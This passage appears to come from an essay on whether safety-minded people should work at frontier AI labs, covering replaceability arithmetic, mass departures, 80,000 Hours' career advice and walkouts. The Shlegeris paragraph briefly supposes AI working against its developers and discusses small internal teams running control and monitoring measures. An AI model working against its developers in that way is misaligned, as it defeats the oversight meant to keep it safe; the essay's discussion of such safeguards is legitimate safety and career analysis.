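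A shortage of talent makes a safety job look better but a capability job look worse. If the labs can't find enough good engineers, each one who joins speeds up development, so people who take capability jobs can't reassure themselves, as they often do, that somebody else would have done the work just as well. Anyone who claims to be irreplaceable in safety work but completely replaceable in capability work needs to explain the difference.

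One possible reason is that the runner-up has the same skills but cares less about safety. The commenter on Ellen's post who thought worried engineers were persuasive used this reasoning to defend even capability jobs, like the one in the last row of the table. The result of joining in that row is slightly positive, but only because the engineer adds no more to the lab's capability than the runner-up would and has nothing useful to do elsewhere. If the engineer is even moderately better than the runner-up, the result is negative.

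Safety work outside the labs has probably become more valuable, at least for experienced people. A commenter on *Reasons for and against* argued that safety funding was so scarce that someone who turned down a lab job might find no other safety work, or might take money from somebody else. By October 2026 some places had more money. Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, his nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and that LawZero was short of time and people. He was recruiting, so he had an interest in making work outside the labs sound attractive, but the funding commitments were real. Junior people still face much more competition for jobs outside the labs.

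Outside jobs have other candidates too. If you turn down a nonprofit post where you would have achieved 4 units, and the person hired instead achieves 3, the nonprofit loses only 1. Correcting for this changes the first row from −3 to 0. Applying the replacement argument only to the lab job therefore makes joining look worse than it is.

80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It is hard to model, but this view is too dismissive, because whether someone should take a lab job so often depends on it. 80,000 Hours also makes a moral point that estimates of impact leave out. If you think the work is harmful, there is a strong case in ordinary morality against doing it yourself, even if someone else would do it anyway.

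### If all the concerned people left

The calculation considers one person's choice while holding everyone else's fixed. But many concerned people are reading the same arguments, and if they all left, the labs would change in ways that can't be predicted from the effect of one departure. Some writers call this evaporative cooling, and it is a version of Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice.

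Suppose all 100 safety-concerned employees at a lab of 1,000 leave, and the lab replaces them with ordinary AI researchers. If 3% of the replacements are safety-concerned, which is the low figure from the large survey of AI researchers, the lab will have three safety-concerned employees. Even if the true share were several times higher, far fewer people than before would object to a dangerous plan.

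When Jason asked Elmore what would happen if effective altruists left the labs en masse, she replied that "almost nothing would change at the labs". Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and many of them work on AI risk. Elmore thought the companies would follow their own plans whoever filled the jobs, while the movement outside would become clearer and less powerless. In her view, lab jobs do the most harm by keeping people from speaking out, including people who don't work at a lab but hope to or have friends who do.

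Cotton-Barratt accepted that this could happen, but thought ambitions for a career in AI policy silenced more people than lab jobs did. He also saw it as a reason for some people, but not everyone, to keep their distance from the labs. Former and current lab staff can speak with more authority, as the reaction to Coxon and to the colleagues who supported him showed.

OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's classifiers would probably have been weaker without safety-concerned staff, which is hard to reconcile with Elmore's claim that almost nothing would change without them. But she may be right that these staff can't stop a lab from training more powerful models.

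In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research considered what ten employees could do if they took seriously the danger of AI working against its developers, at a company that mostly didn't. They would have little political capital, so their safety measures would have to use few resources and not get in anyone's way. Otherwise the company might find it easier to fire them than to tolerate them. He assumed they would have about 3% of the company's computing power, and thought ten such people were "much better than zero".

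Several readers found this optimistic. A commenter with experience at Google thought that almost anything useful would disrupt someone else's work, and that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably achieve little. This commenter expected them to get closer to 0.3% of the computing power, which would still be enough for some useful research. Another reader thought 3% of a lab's computing power was probably more than the share OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and never delivered.

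The Google commenter conceded that a small team might be able to go back and check records of how the company had used its own models. OpenAI's experience supports both sides, since its monitoring was useful but the company extended it only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave companies with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. Most of the departed staff he had talked to left because they found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, not in protest. A commenter disagreed, counting around six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

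A credible threat by many staff to quit might achieve more than actually quitting. OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, but nobody has yet used a threat on that scale to slow a lab down.

Even a successful walkout at one lab could help a less careful rival. Anthropic probably has the most employees who would join, so a walkout might set it back the most. Ellen would still "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" than idealists take the jobs, because if a community openly refused to work at the labs, the labs' conduct would look as bad as he thinks it is. His plan depends on the public or governments restraining the labs before their less careful staff cause a disaster.

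Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described colleagues who felt they had to choose between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which risked taking part in enormous harm. Benton had left Anthropic more than a week before Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR. He thought governments wouldn't find the will to restrain the companies while the public couldn't see what was happening inside them. Anthropic lost a safety researcher when he left, but an outside evaluator gained someone who knew how the company worked, so the loss to safety was probably small.

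### Which job and which lab

80,000 Hours' advice on which lab jobs to take has become more cautious. In June 2023, its guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" could do a lot to reduce the risks from AI, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach as a benefit. After a substantial update in August 2024, the guide said that "some roles" could, and described influence on the lab as only a possible bonus. It also called it a "pretty reasonable" rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI.

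80,000 Hours' overall verdict was still "it's complicated" in September 2026. It had added a passage about OpenAI's attempt to end its nonprofit's direct control of the company, but its comparison of the labs still dated from summer 2024, before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours discloses both the funding and the marriage, and neither shows that its advice is wrong.

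80,000 Hours recommends considering jobs in alignment research, governance, safety policy and information security. It warns against most others, including sales, fundraising and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to want it to succeed. Among kinds of capability work, it says that training larger models probably speeds up progress most and that adapting finished models to particular uses probably speeds it up less, though good products still attract investment.

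Some people argue that one person's capability work matters little because so many others do it. One anonymous expert told 80,000 Hours that a leading AI conference had about 6,000 authors in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by only 1/6,000, and the experience could make that person much more useful to safety later. But the average conference author contributes far less to frontier models than someone who trains them at OpenAI or Anthropic. 80,000 Hours was wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse harmful work.

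Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours' job board undermined much of its caution. Readers could go straight from a lab's advert to the application without seeing the warnings, and some of the listed jobs seemed to help the labs grow commercially. 80,000 Hours removed one job he had flagged but defended the rest, saying that even jobs outside safety could be the best step for some readers.

The best lab for a safety researcher may not be the most careful one. 80,000 Hours thinks it is much better to work for a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams to address them. But Shlegeris thinks one more person adds much less to safeguards at Anthropic than at a less careful lab, because many people at Anthropic will already be trying to add reasonable ones. He still thinks Anthropic can be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

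Both views can be right, because a careless lab has weaker runners-up for safety jobs but uses less of what its safety staff produce. Suppose your research would be worth 10 units at Anthropic and the runner-up would achieve 8, so you would add 2. At a careless lab, managers might apply only 40% of your work, leaving 4 units, but the runner-up might achieve only 1, so you would add 3. If the careless lab applied only 20% of your work, you would add 1 unit there, and Anthropic would be the better choice.

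A lab's carelessness gives no similar reason to take a capability job there. An engineer who makes a careless company's models more powerful increases the danger and has little chance of persuading its leaders to slow down. Capability work at a careful lab is easier to defend, but only if that lab's success makes the others safer.

Someone who joins can reduce the risk of staying too long. 80,000 Hours advises keeping friends and savings that don't depend on the company, and watching for changes in the job, since it has heard of labs steering applicants for safety jobs towards other work. Jason suggested that people publicly commit to two sets of limits, one for seriously considering leaving and one for leaving. Anthropic revised its promise to pause, and an employee can revise a private limit just as easily, so it helps if people outside the company know the original limit.
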